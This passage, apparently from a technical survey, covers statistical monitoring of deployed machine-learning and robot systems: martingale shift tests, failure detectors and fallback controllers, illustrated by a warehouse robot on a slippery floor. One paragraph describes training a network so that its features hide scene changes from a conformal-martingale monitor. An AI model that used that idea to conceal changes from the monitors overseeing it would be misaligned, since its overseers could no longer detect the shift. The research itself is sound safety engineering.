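In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed running such a test alongside a prediction algorithm to detect when it needs retraining. However, the test also reacts to changes that don't require retraining, which happen constantly in a warehouse. It can also miss changes that matter. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) ran conformal martingales 50 times on a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, and only a small fraction of the runs detected it. They prefer to track the model's error rate directly.

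WATCH also uses martingales, but it runs two. The main one uses prediction errors as scores, so it requires the outcomes. The second uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance from its nearest neighbour. When the second martingale passes a set level, WATCH begins to correct the first for a covariate shift. It trains a small classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and uses it to estimate how often each kind of input now occurs relative to before. It then weights each old score by that ratio when it computes the p-value.

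Suppose that 80% of the robot's recorded trips were slow and 20% were fast, and that fast trips always end in larger prediction errors. A new work schedule then makes half the trips fast. With ordinary ranks, the average p-value falls to 0.35 and the gambler's wealth grows, even though the robot brakes exactly as before. WATCH would weight each recorded fast stop by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each slow one by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The p-values of new fast stops would then spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and those of slow stops from 0.5 to 1, so the combined p-values would be uniform again and would not trigger an alarm.

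If reweighting can't make the p-values uniform, the main martingale grows and WATCH raises an alarm. If the input martingale has also grown, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct, such as speeds at which the robot has never driven. Otherwise, it diagnoses a concept shift. The resurfaced floor fits this diagnosis because the robot drives at its usual speeds and only its stopping distances change.

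This diagnosis is less reliable than the alarm. The input martingale may stay low because a change in the inputs is too subtle to detect. If the warehouse changes both its floor and its schedule over the same weekend, both martingales may rise, and the rule will identify only the schedule change.

Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless shift on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers health care spending in the United States. After 500 ordinary records, they biased the sampling to change the mix of people. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH did not, and WATCH's intervals became narrower. In a smaller test on photographs with altered brightness, WATCH stayed below the alarm level for the two milder mixtures and passed it for the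 most severe.

They also measured how many observations each method needed, on average, to detect a harmful concept shift in three real datasets:

| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Adapting to harmless shifts barely slowed WATCH's detection of harmful ones, and both martingales detected harmful shifts at least three times as fast as tracking the error rate did. All three methods were set to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Under a looser standard, which required an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm, tracking the error rate was nearly as fast as the martingales on two of the three datasets.

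A later revision of the WATCH paper corrected its theory. The original theorem stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. The revision gives a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is individually uniform but the third depends on the second. Prinster and colleagues found the error with the help of Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic. They added an assumption called *bag sufficiency*, under which a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The covariate shifts that WATCH adapts to satisfy this assumption automatically, so the experiments remain valid. Anyone extending the method to other kinds of change must check the assumption, which fails, for example, for brakes whose grip depends on how hard the last stop was.

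### When the new floor enters the record

The standard test adds every new score to the record. After the weekend the record fills up with long slides, so the robot increasingly compares each new slide with earlier long ones. If every error on the new floor exceeds all 19 old ones, the p-value of the k-th new stop averages k / (2(19 + k)). This average is 0.025 for the first stop, 0.25 for the 19th and 0.45 for the 171st, by which time the new floor looks almost normal.

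Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination. It does little harm in the warehouse example because the change is so large that the wealth still passes 100 after about 15 stops. A subtle change is easier to miss. It may take hundreds of stops to detect, and by then the record may contain so many new scores that they no longer look unusual. Changes soon after installation are also hard to detect, because there are few old scores to outweigh the new ones. This may be why Podkopaev and Ramdas's martingales did somewhat better when the shift came after a period of normal use.

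The obvious remedy is to compare every new stop with a fixed set of old ones. Done naively, this breaks the guarantee. If the 19 reference stops happened to have unusually small errors, ordinary stops will look slightly too long for ever, and the gambler will profit from a floor that never changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge the gambler for the possible error in the reference set. Before a rescaling that keeps the wealth from going negative, their factor is

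1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|b, with b = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where η is the size of the bet and n is the number of reference scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reference set's estimate of the true distribution is off by no more than b anywhere. For δ = 0.1, the charge b is 0.039 with 1,000 reference stops and 0.28 with 19. If every slide again has a p-value of 0.05 and η = −1, the wealth passes 100 after 14 brakings with the larger set and 30 with the smaller.

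Shaer and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any lasting shift that moves the average p-value away from 0.5 by more than the average charge. They tried it on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, using the uncertainty of a classifier's prediction as the score. With 500 or more reference images, the test was faster than the standard one, but with 100 it was not. Its guarantee may not hold if the reference set is unluckily drawn. At a nominal level of 5% and δ = 0.1, the overall chance of a false alarm could therefore be as high as 14.5%, although the rates in experiments have stayed below 5%.

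Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the charge by working out the exact odds. Nineteen reference scores leave 20 gaps into which a new score can fall. The first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. After that, the chance that score number t falls into a given gap is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (19 + t).

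If nothing has changed, the chance that the first slide's error exceeds all 19 old errors is 1/20. If it does, the chance that the second slide's error also exceeds them is 2/21, and if both do, the chance for the third is 3/22. Suppose a gambler stakes half the wealth each time on the next error exceeding all 19 old ones, and spreads the other half over all outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. The three slides then multiply the wealth by 10.5, 5.75 and 4.17, and it passes 100 on the third. This is much faster than 13 brakings, with the same protection against false alarms. However, each ordinary stop halves the gambler's wealth, so the strategy works only if the change comes soon.

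Kuang and Xia use gentler bets that adapt to the data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, they measured how many images each test needed to detect the corruption in 80% of trials:

| Reference images | Exact odds | Standard martingale | Fixed reference with charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

A small reference set still limits what any test can do. An endless stream of new stops reveals everything about the new floor but nothing more about the old one. Kuang and Xia prove that if scores follow a bell curve whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, no test that controls false alarms at level α for every possible distribution can detect the change with probability above

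Φ(μ√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With 19 reference stops, a shift of half a standard deviation and a 1% level, the ceiling is 44%, however long the robot keeps watching. For the slippery floor, which moves the score by more than 13 standard deviations, it is practically 100%.

Tests that use only the average p-value can also miss a change in how spread out the scores are. When Kuang and Xia spread the scores out without moving their centre, both the standard test and the fixed-reference test of Shaer and colleagues almost never detected the change in 1,000 observations, because the p-values piled up near 0 and 1 and still averaged 0.5. A bet on p-values far from 0.5 detected the change in nearly every case. The robot would have this problem if it used signed errors and the new floor were slippery in some places and rough in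 others, which is a good reason to ignore the sign.

### Changes that come late

A floor may stay the same for months before anyone resurfaces it, and the gambler loses money while it does. The bets are fair on average, but a 50% gain doesn't make up for a 50% loss, so the typical wealth shrinks. With ε = −1 and uniform p-values, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of about 0.045 per stop. After 1,000 ordinary stops, the wealth is about e⁻⁴⁵, and the robot needs about 135 slides, instead of 13, to raise it to 100. After 4,000, it needs about 500. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by not betting while the signal is weak, but someone has to choose what counts as weak.

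Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, published in October, solve this by dividing the initial wealth among a series of gamblers, one for each moment at which the change might begin. Each keeps its share in cash until its turn. The gambler who starts at observation s receives the share

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

The shares add up to 1, so the gamblers together play one game with a starting wealth of 1, and Ville's inequality still applies. Once started, each gambler averages over all constant bets, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far. This method comes from investment portfolio theory and leaves engineers no bet size or threshold to tune. The test uses the same fixed reference set and charge as Shaer and colleagues.

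The effect is clearest when the simple ε = −1 bet replaces the portfolio. The gambler who starts after 1,000 ordinary stops holds a share of about 1/69,000 and needs 43 slides, rather than 135, to turn it into 100. The gambler who starts after 4,000 stops holds about 1/397,000 and needs 48 slides, rather than 500.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. When the mean of simulated scores rose by one standard deviation, Shaer and colleagues' test had a median delay of 24 observations if the change was immediate and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. For the later change, the new test detected 90% of cases within 72 observations, while the older test took 245. After 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 observations for the new test and 245 for the older one. Across the settings they tried, the new test was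 two to five times as fast after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. The two tests were about equally fast when the simulated scores changed immediately.

Some dependence on the length of the normal period is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if a detector's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, then for every large t there is a time of change between t and 2t at which its expected delay is at least of the order of

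ln(t/α) / KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one observation made after the change provides for the new distribution over the old. The limit holds even for a detector that knows both distributions in advance. The total false-alarm risk, α, has to cover an unlimited run, so only about α/t is available for any one moment around time t. An alarm at that moment therefore needs evidence of about ln(t/α). Each observation contributes KL on average, so gathering that evidence takes about ln(t/α)/KL observations.

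For two bell curves whose means are d standard deviations apart, KL is d²/2. With d = 1, α = 1% and 4,000 normal stops, the formula gives 12.9/0.5, or about 26 stops. For the slippery floor it gives less than one stop, so the robot's delay of dozens of stops in the example above comes from its ranks and cautious bets, not from this limit.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, reached the same logarithmic rate a month earlier for tests whose record keeps growing. They show that the standard martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the normal period. A version restarted at every observation achieves a delay of ln T / KL after a long normal period T, and no detector with the same guarantee can do better in that limit. Contamination matters less in this setting because, after a long normal period, most of the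 scores in the record come from before the change.

An operator who can accept an occasional false alarm can avoid the growing delay. The older CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures control the *average run length*, meaning the expected time before a false alarm. With that guarantee, the delay of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's restarted test depends on the chosen run length, not on when the change comes. A false alarm is then certain to occur eventually. An average run length of 20,000 observations would mean a false alarm about every 33 minutes for a camera at ten frames a second, but every few months for a robot that brakes 200 times a day.

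The computing requirements support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues' method needs memory that grows with the square of the number of observations. Their longest timed run used 12,000 observations, which a camera produces in 20 minutes and this robot's brakes produce in two months.

### Slow drift and missing labels

A floor can also wear smooth over a year. Such gradual change is hard to detect against a growing record, because by the time the slides are noticeably longer, the record already contains many that are nearly as long. A fixed reference set avoids this problem. In simulations where the mean rose steadily, Shaer and colleagues' test detected the drift sooner than the standard martingale at each of three speeds, and Kuang and Xia's test detected it sooner still.

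The early part of a drift is still hard to detect. With 1,000 reference scores that follow a bell curve, the mean has to move by about 0.14 standard deviations before bets in Shaer and colleagues' test gain anything on average, because the test deducts more than the signal adds until then. Liu and colleagues' bounds on detection delay assume that the data jump to a single new distribution and stay there. Their test did well on simulated drifts, but they say their theory doesn't cover gradual or recurring changes.

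A fixed reference set has the opposite problem over long periods. Few buildings stay the same for years, so the test will eventually raise an alarm that is correct but of no practical use. Engineers then have to collect a new reference set and restart the test, as they do after they update the model.

Missing labels are a more serious obstacle. The robot can measure its true stopping distance a second after it brakes, so the main martingale in WATCH could run on every stop. Its perception model gets no similar feedback on whether an object it classified as a pallet really was one. If staff check a sample of images once a week, the test can't detect a concept shift before the next check, whatever its guarantee. The sample also has to be representative, because reviewing only images from collisions would fill the stream with errors even if the model were no worse than before.

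When labels aren't available, engineers instead use scores such as the uncertainty of the classifier's prediction, as in the ImageNet-C experiments. The sequential test limits false alarms when engineers check such a score repeatedly, but it can't detect a change that doesn't affect the score.

Recording only whether each task succeeded also loses information. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, describes a warehouse robot that places objects into a container while the lighting, background and objects change. A monitor that records only successes and failures detects no shift as long as the robot keeps succeeding. This avoids needless alarms, but the first sign of trouble is then a rise in failures. Majumdar uses this effect deliberately by training a network so that its features hide such changes from a conformal martingale, because a policy that ignores a table's colour should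 also work on tables of other colours. A monitor that reads those features would be unlikely to detect that the tables had changed.

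## Predicting task failure and choosing a safe response

A robot may cope with an unfamiliar scene, and it can still fail in a familiar one. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions rather than how well it recognises unfamiliar data. For a whole robot, the equivalent is to monitor how well it performs its task.

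### A limit on how badly the robot should do

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) developed an early test of this kind in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. It applies to a *policy*, the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. The robot tries its task in a series of environments, such as rooms with different obstacles, and scores each trial from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Farid and colleagues count new environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's average score there is higher than under the training conditions.

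They first need an upper limit on the average cost under the training conditions. The average over the training environments is too optimistic, because training fitted the policy to those environments. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a margin to correct for this. Engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies before they see any data. Training turns P₀ into another distribution P, from which they draw one policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

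C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, with R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

C_D is the average cost over all environments the training distribution could produce, and C_S is the average over the m training environments. D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the policy distribution from its starting point. The margin grows with D₂ because a policy that moved far may have memorised its training environments. The margin shrinks as m increases. With δ = 0.01, it is at least 0.14 for 500 environments and 0.03 for 10,000.

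The robot then tries n new environments. Suppose its average cost there exceeds the upper limit by τ. If the new conditions were no worse than the old ones, the probability of an average cost this high would be

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²).

For the warehouse robot, let the cost be 1 if it slides too close to an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and let the upper limit be 0.1. The test needs more stops to detect milder harm. If the robot slides too close at every stop on the new floor, τ is 0.9 and p falls to 0.039 after two stops. If it does so at half of the stops, p falls below 0.05 after ten stops, and if it does so at one in five, after 150.

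Farid and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift 500 different mugs. They report an upper limit of 0.1, which is presumably rounded, since the margin alone is at least 0.14. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the test detected the change after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. It raised no alarm for new mugs from the training distribution.

They also flew a small drone between obstacles, ten times in each condition. A fan blowing at about 5 metres per second raised an alarm, but courses with fewer obstacles and the move from simulation to the real drone did not. The policy received only a depth image, which contains no information about wind, so no detector based on that image or on the policy's output could have detected the fan. The test was less successful on courses with narrower gaps, where its confidence reached only about 0.81, short of the 0.95 needed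 for an alarm.

The PAC-Bayes test most clearly outperformed familiarity scores on simulated courses with four randomly placed obstacles, where the policy did about as well as in training. The test flagged 0.1% of the sets of these courses, while a detector based on the maximum softmax probability flagged every set.

A second version of the test can also classify an environment as harmless. It does so only when the average cost is clearly below the training level, and it returns "unknown" when the evidence is inconclusive. Engineers can set the two error rates separately. For a dangerous task, Farid and colleagues suggest allowing many false alarms but few false "harmless" results. An "unknown" doesn't count as an error in either rate, so a test that rarely classifies a harmful environment as harmless may still fail to detect most harmful changes.

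Unlike a test martingale, the PAC-Bayes test is valid only for a number of trials that the engineers fix in advance, not for repeated checks. More fundamentally, the test can't detect anything until the robot has failed. That may be acceptable when the failures are a few dropped bowls, but not when they are collisions with people. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead.

### Warnings during the task

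Most recent work on predicting failure concerns robot arms trained by imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. The policy generates a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. A failure detector computes a score during the attempt and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, ideally while someone can still intervene.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector, using only successful runs, because a robot can fail in more ways than anyone could demonstrate. Their best-performing score for how unfamiliar an observation is comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The network tends to turn an unfamiliar observation into a vector too long to be typical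 noise, so the score is the vector's squared length.

Even successful runs score higher at some stages of a task than at others, so the threshold changes with time. From a set of successful calibration runs, Xu and colleagues compute the average score μ_t at each time t and a width h_t, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds

η_t = μ_t + h_t.

Conformal prediction sets the width so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α, provided the run is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

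Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including placing a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to the other, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To change the conditions, they moved the simulated camera up by 10 cm in the middle of a run, crumpled the real towel, or replaced it with one of a new colour. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever score worked best in each setting, whereas an engineer has to choose the score beforehand.

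### Combining two kinds of evidence

FAIL-Detect's best score uses only the observations, so it can raise an alarm in an unfamiliar scene that the policy handles well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do.

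FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on data from successful runs. The gap between their outputs tends to grow on unfamiliar observations because the second network wasn't trained on them. To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws many possible action sequences from the policy and computes their entropy, which is low when the sequences form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because it would also be high when a robot could pass an obstacle on either the left or the right, even though both plans may be fine.

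FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps. Römer and colleagues found that decisions based on a single step caused many more false alarms. They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The results depended heavily on how they combined the scores and set the thresholds:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time of alarm (share of maximum run length) |
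|---|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | band over the whole run | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| both scores are high | one constant value | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| both scores are high | separate value at each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| either score is high | one constant value | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| either score is high | separate value at each moment | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues prefer the method in the third row, which best balances accuracy and early warning on their measure. It interrupts about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. It also has no formal limit on false alarms over a whole run, because it controls them only at each moment.

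The first two rows do have such a limit, which Römer and colleagues varied between 1% and 10%, but the false alarm rates were still 16% and 13%. One likely reason is that the test included successful runs in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train and calibrate the detector, which violates the proof's assumptions.

### Reading the policy's internal features

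*Vision-language-action models* are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, so one model can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that they succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. A detector that treats every new task as a failure would be useless for these models.

Gu and colleagues noticed that the model's internal features tend to move into the same region when it is failing, whatever the task. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to compute a failure score from those features, and set a time-varying threshold for the score, like FAIL-Detect's. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step. On simulated tasks it had not trained on, its AUROC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Gu and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, using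 30 successes and 30 failures for each.

Part of this performance may come from the length of the runs. Römer and colleagues found that a score summed over a whole run can identify failures largely because failed runs last longer. The simpler version of SAFE sums its output this way, but a version that does not did almost as well, at 0.77, so the summing is probably not essential. Run length may still matter, though, because Gu and colleagues calculated the AUROC from the highest score in each run, which also tends to be higher in longer runs.

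SAFE's training labels are also flawed, because if a robot works well for a minute and then drops a pot, they mark the whole minute as failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people mark when each failure began. To save labour, they first trained the detector on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as frozen motion or plans that contradict each other from one step to the next, and then had people label only the runs the detector was most uncertain about.

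On new simulated tasks, FailureSpot distinguished failing moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.905 for a policy called π0, compared with 0.766 for SAFE. For another policy, OpenVLA, it was no better than SAFE. The experiments also cast doubt on how well SAFE carries over to new tasks. Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on three of ten tasks and tested them on the other seven, whereas Gu and colleagues had trained SAFE on seven and tested it on three. SAFE's AUROC for whole runs of OpenVLA was 0.73 in the original tests but 0.55 in the new ones. The two groups used different runs, but a detector trained on only a few tasks probably learns much that is specific to them.

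### Predicting what should happen next

The most relevant detector for the slippery floor learns how the world normally responds to the robot. A *world model* is a network that predicts the next observation from recent observations and actions. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one on normal runs only and used the uncertainty of its predictions as the failure score. In a simulation where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the uncertainty rose when they halved or removed the block's friction. The images at first looked the same as before, but the block moved differently.

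Ward and colleagues also tested the method on a two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely to handle cables in a data centre. The method caught 95.1% of failures, mostly dropped cables, and passed 87.9% of normal runs. In one example, the uncertainty rose before the cable fell. Both percentages are averages over 32 ways of splitting the calibration data, and they are imprecise because the test contained only nine failures and seven normal runs. In any one split, a different result on a single normal run would change the second figure by 14 percentage points.

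The world model's uncertainty also rose when Ward and colleagues changed the simulated block from blue to orange or green, although colour would make no difference to a task that depends only on the block's shape and weight. They acknowledge that a harmless change in the background could cause a false alarm. A score based only on the warehouse robot's stopping distances would not have this problem.

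### Thresholds in changed conditions

All these thresholds come from runs under known conditions. The guarantee limits how often the detector interrupts successful runs of the same kind, but it does not ensure that the detector catches failures. After a shift, successful runs may differ from those used to set the thresholds, so even the limit on false alarms can fail.

Suppose the warehouse robot leaves plenty of room in front of a pallet and slides for a metre on the new floor before stopping safely. The delivery succeeds, but its score may be higher than any from the old floor. If every successful delivery now scores this high, the false alarm rate is 100%, even though the engineers set it to 5%. A shift can also produce failures with ordinary scores, for example if the policy misclassifies a new object as a familiar one with high confidence.

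In Xu and colleagues' experiments on a real robot, most of the detectors did worse in changed conditions when their thresholds came from familiar ones, and in some tests they flagged nearly every successful run. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, since the successful runs were often slow or jerky. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs means operating the robot there before it has a reliable detector.

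In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for shifts by repeating its training tasks with deliberate changes, such as distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions. They ran the policy again each time because a changed scene can lead to different actions. They used the new runs to train the detector and to set its threshold, which therefore reflects how successful runs vary across conditions. In the warehouse, engineers would have to test the robot on several floors before delivering it.

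SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE in all four combinations of policy and setting. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and a perfect score is 1. Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged the score over many thresholds.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
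| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The last column shows how low the starting point was. On the real robot with π0, a detector that raised an alarm on every run would have scored higher than SAFECAST, because more than half the runs failed. The average includes thresholds that allow up to 90% false alarms, which few engineers would choose, so a well-chosen threshold might give a better score.

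Rajaprakash and colleagues say that SAFECAST doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail on changes unlike those tested in advance. If the engineers had tested the robot on dusty and wet floors but not on this coating, they would have to hope that the coating's effects were similar enough to those of dust and water.

### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a safe way to respond. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors for machine learning examine only the alarm. The studies of FAIL-Detect, FIPER, SAFE, SAFECAST, FailureSpot and the world model likewise measure how well the alarm works, but not whether a response to it prevents harm.

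Slowing down is usually the response that disrupts the task least. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so on a floor with a third of the grip, the robot can still stop within 0.34 metres if it slows from 2 metres per second to 2/√3, or about 1.15. If the exact friction value is unknown, the robot can assume 0.1, the lowest value the engineers allowed for, which gives a safe speed of about 0.82 metres per second.

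A lower speed limit alone does not prevent a collision if the controller still calculates its braking point from the old friction value. At 1.15 metres per second, it calculates a stopping distance of 0.11 m and brakes that far from the pallet, but the robot now needs 0.34 m to stop and hits the pallet at about 0.94 metres per second. The slow mode must therefore also set the braking point at 0.34 m from the pallet, and engineers should test the speed limit and braking point together before they install the robot.

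Stopping is the next option, and it often suits a warehouse robot or an arm above a table. It takes more work, because somebody has to find out what is wrong and restart the machine. With FIPER's preferred setting, a robot would stop in about 35 of every 100 runs that were going well. Engineers can reduce these unnecessary stops by using a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for stopping. Where a failure could hurt someone, Römer and colleagues suggest the more sensitive rule, which raises an alarm when either score is high.

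A robot can also ask a person to take over or to identify what it has seen. This works well once the robot has stopped, because the person has time to look, but it works badly in a moving car. A car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the situation. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a driver is hazardous whenever the situation requires a fast reaction.

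For some perception faults, the system can get a more reliable reading instead of changing what it does. It can switch to a backup sensor, examine part of the scene at higher resolution, or use a less specific label, such as "vehicle" when it can't tell a car from a truck. None of these would help with the slippery floor, because the robot already sees the pallets correctly.

### Fallback controllers and the Simplex architecture

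A *fallback controller* is a simple controller that engineers have verified separately and that takes over when they no longer trust the main one. The standard arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a main controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a fallback controller, and a small program that switches between them. Engineers need to verify only the fallback controller and the switching program. Ferreira and colleagues cite a version called neural Simplex, in which the main controller is a neural network.

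The switching program must act while the fallback controller can still prevent harm. Engineers first work out the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe. The program leaves the main controller in charge only if the machine will still be in that set whatever the main controller does before the next check. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback controller.

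Suppose the warehouse robot's fallback controller simply brakes as hard as it can. The robot's state is its speed v and its distance x from the nearest stationary obstacle, which a laser can measure without the perception model. If the program checks every T seconds and the robot is already at its top speed, the main controller may continue as long as

x − vT ≥ v² / (2μg).

The left side is the distance that will remain at the next check, and the right side is the distance the robot needs to stop. With v = 2, T = 0.1 and μ = 0.6, the program takes over when an obstacle is less than 0.54 m away. The robot will still stop in time whatever brought it so close, including a software fault or a badly trained network in the main controller.

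This guarantee depends on the same friction value as the main controller. On the new floor, the program should switch at 1.22 m, but it will wait until 0.54 m unless someone corrects μ. By then, even with immediate full braking, the robot will hit the pallet at about 1.4 m/s. A separate controller protects against faults in the main one, but not against a mistaken assumption that both share.

The engineers can avoid this by calculating the recoverable set with the lowest friction value they think possible. With μ = 0.1, the program takes over whenever anything is within 2.24 m. This is safe on all three floors but makes the robot almost useless in a narrow aisle. It is better to use the measured value while the evidence supports it and switch to the cautious value when several stops in a row are too long. The failure detector then selects which friction value the switching program uses and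 does not have to predict each collision.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that simple controllers that don't depend on machine learning are often hard to design for systems that rely on vision. The warehouse robot can detect an obstacle with a laser, but a car may need a neural network to find the edge of the road. Its fallback controller may then rely on the same perception model that triggered the alarm.

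### Recovering and asking for demonstrations

Angelos Filos, Panagiotis Tigas and colleagues combined detection, recovery and requests for help in an early system for simulated driving. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), they trained an ensemble of models on expert driving. Each model estimates how likely an expert is to follow a proposed route. When their estimates differ widely, the system treats the scene as unfamiliar.

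To recover, the car can choose the route whose worst rating is best. If q_k(y | x) is the probability that model k gives to route y in scene x, it chooses

y* = argmax over y of [min over k of log q_k(y | x)].

Suppose three models give one route scores of −1, −1 and −6, and another −3, −3 and −4. The first has the better average, but one model assigns it a very low likelihood. The rule picks the second because its lowest score is higher. This lets the system respond to an unfamiliar scene without changing any model, but it fails if all the models share the same mistake.

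If the disagreement is too great, an extended version requests a demonstration from an expert driver and uses it to adapt. Filos and colleagues tested the system on simulated scenes absent from its training, such as roundabouts and hills. It outperformed the alternatives they compared it with but recovered from only some of the shifts.

Later research has made more progress on detection than on recovery. Römer and colleagues suggest that an early alarm could prompt expert demonstrations, but they do not test this. Rajaprakash and colleagues propose that supervisors who stop or correct the robot could also supply new training data. Ward and colleagues suggest that the robot could search for actions that make its world model less uncertain, much as Filos and colleagues' planner avoids routes that are implausible under any one of its models.

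### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm that stops above a table will usually stay safe, but many machines cannot safely stop wherever they are. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, so Ferreira and colleagues list emergency braking on a highway as a response that may not be safe. A drone cannot switch off its motors in the air and has to land. Over a city, it may need a neural network to check that nobody is underneath, so even its emergency procedure can depend on a learned model.

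An alarm must also come early enough for the robot to respond. The warehouse robot needs 1.02 m to stop on the new floor, so an alarm half a metre from a pallet comes too late for any response that relies on braking. Xu and colleagues found that one earlier detector usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. Engineers can learn from such an alarm that something went wrong, but it comes too late to trigger a fallback controller.

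Where stopping is dangerous, the first choice is a fallback that engineers have tested in advance, such as using a backup sensor to drive a car to the shoulder. An untested change to the main controller while the car is moving adds a new risk when the car is already in danger. Such a change makes sense only if continuing unchanged, stopping and every available fallback are all more dangerous, and the machine will rarely have enough information to judge that.

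The warehouse robot has an easier choice. If the cause is a patch of oil, the robot can drive slowly until someone cleans the floor, after which a new friction value would be wrong. The new coating is permanent, so at 1.15 metres per second every trip would take about 73% longer for as long as the robot works there, which is a good reason to adapt. The update isn't urgent, because the robot can stay in its slow mode while it measures the floor and someone checks the new value.

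## Adjusting an installed model with data from deployment

In its slow mode, the warehouse robot can measure the new floor. If it brakes as hard as it can from a speed v and slides a distance d before it stops, the stopping formula gives a friction value of

μ̂ = v² / (2gd).

A full stop from 1.15 m/s takes 0.34 m on the new coating, which gives 0.2. Any one stop may be unrepresentative, so the robot moves its stored value only part of the way towards each measurement:

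μ_new = μ_old + k(μ̂ − μ_old).

With k = 0.2, the stored value falls from 0.6 to 0.52 after the first stop and to 0.24 after the tenth. A larger k lowers the value in fewer stops, but it also makes a single patch of spilt oil change the value more. The robot stays in its slow mode until the value settles.

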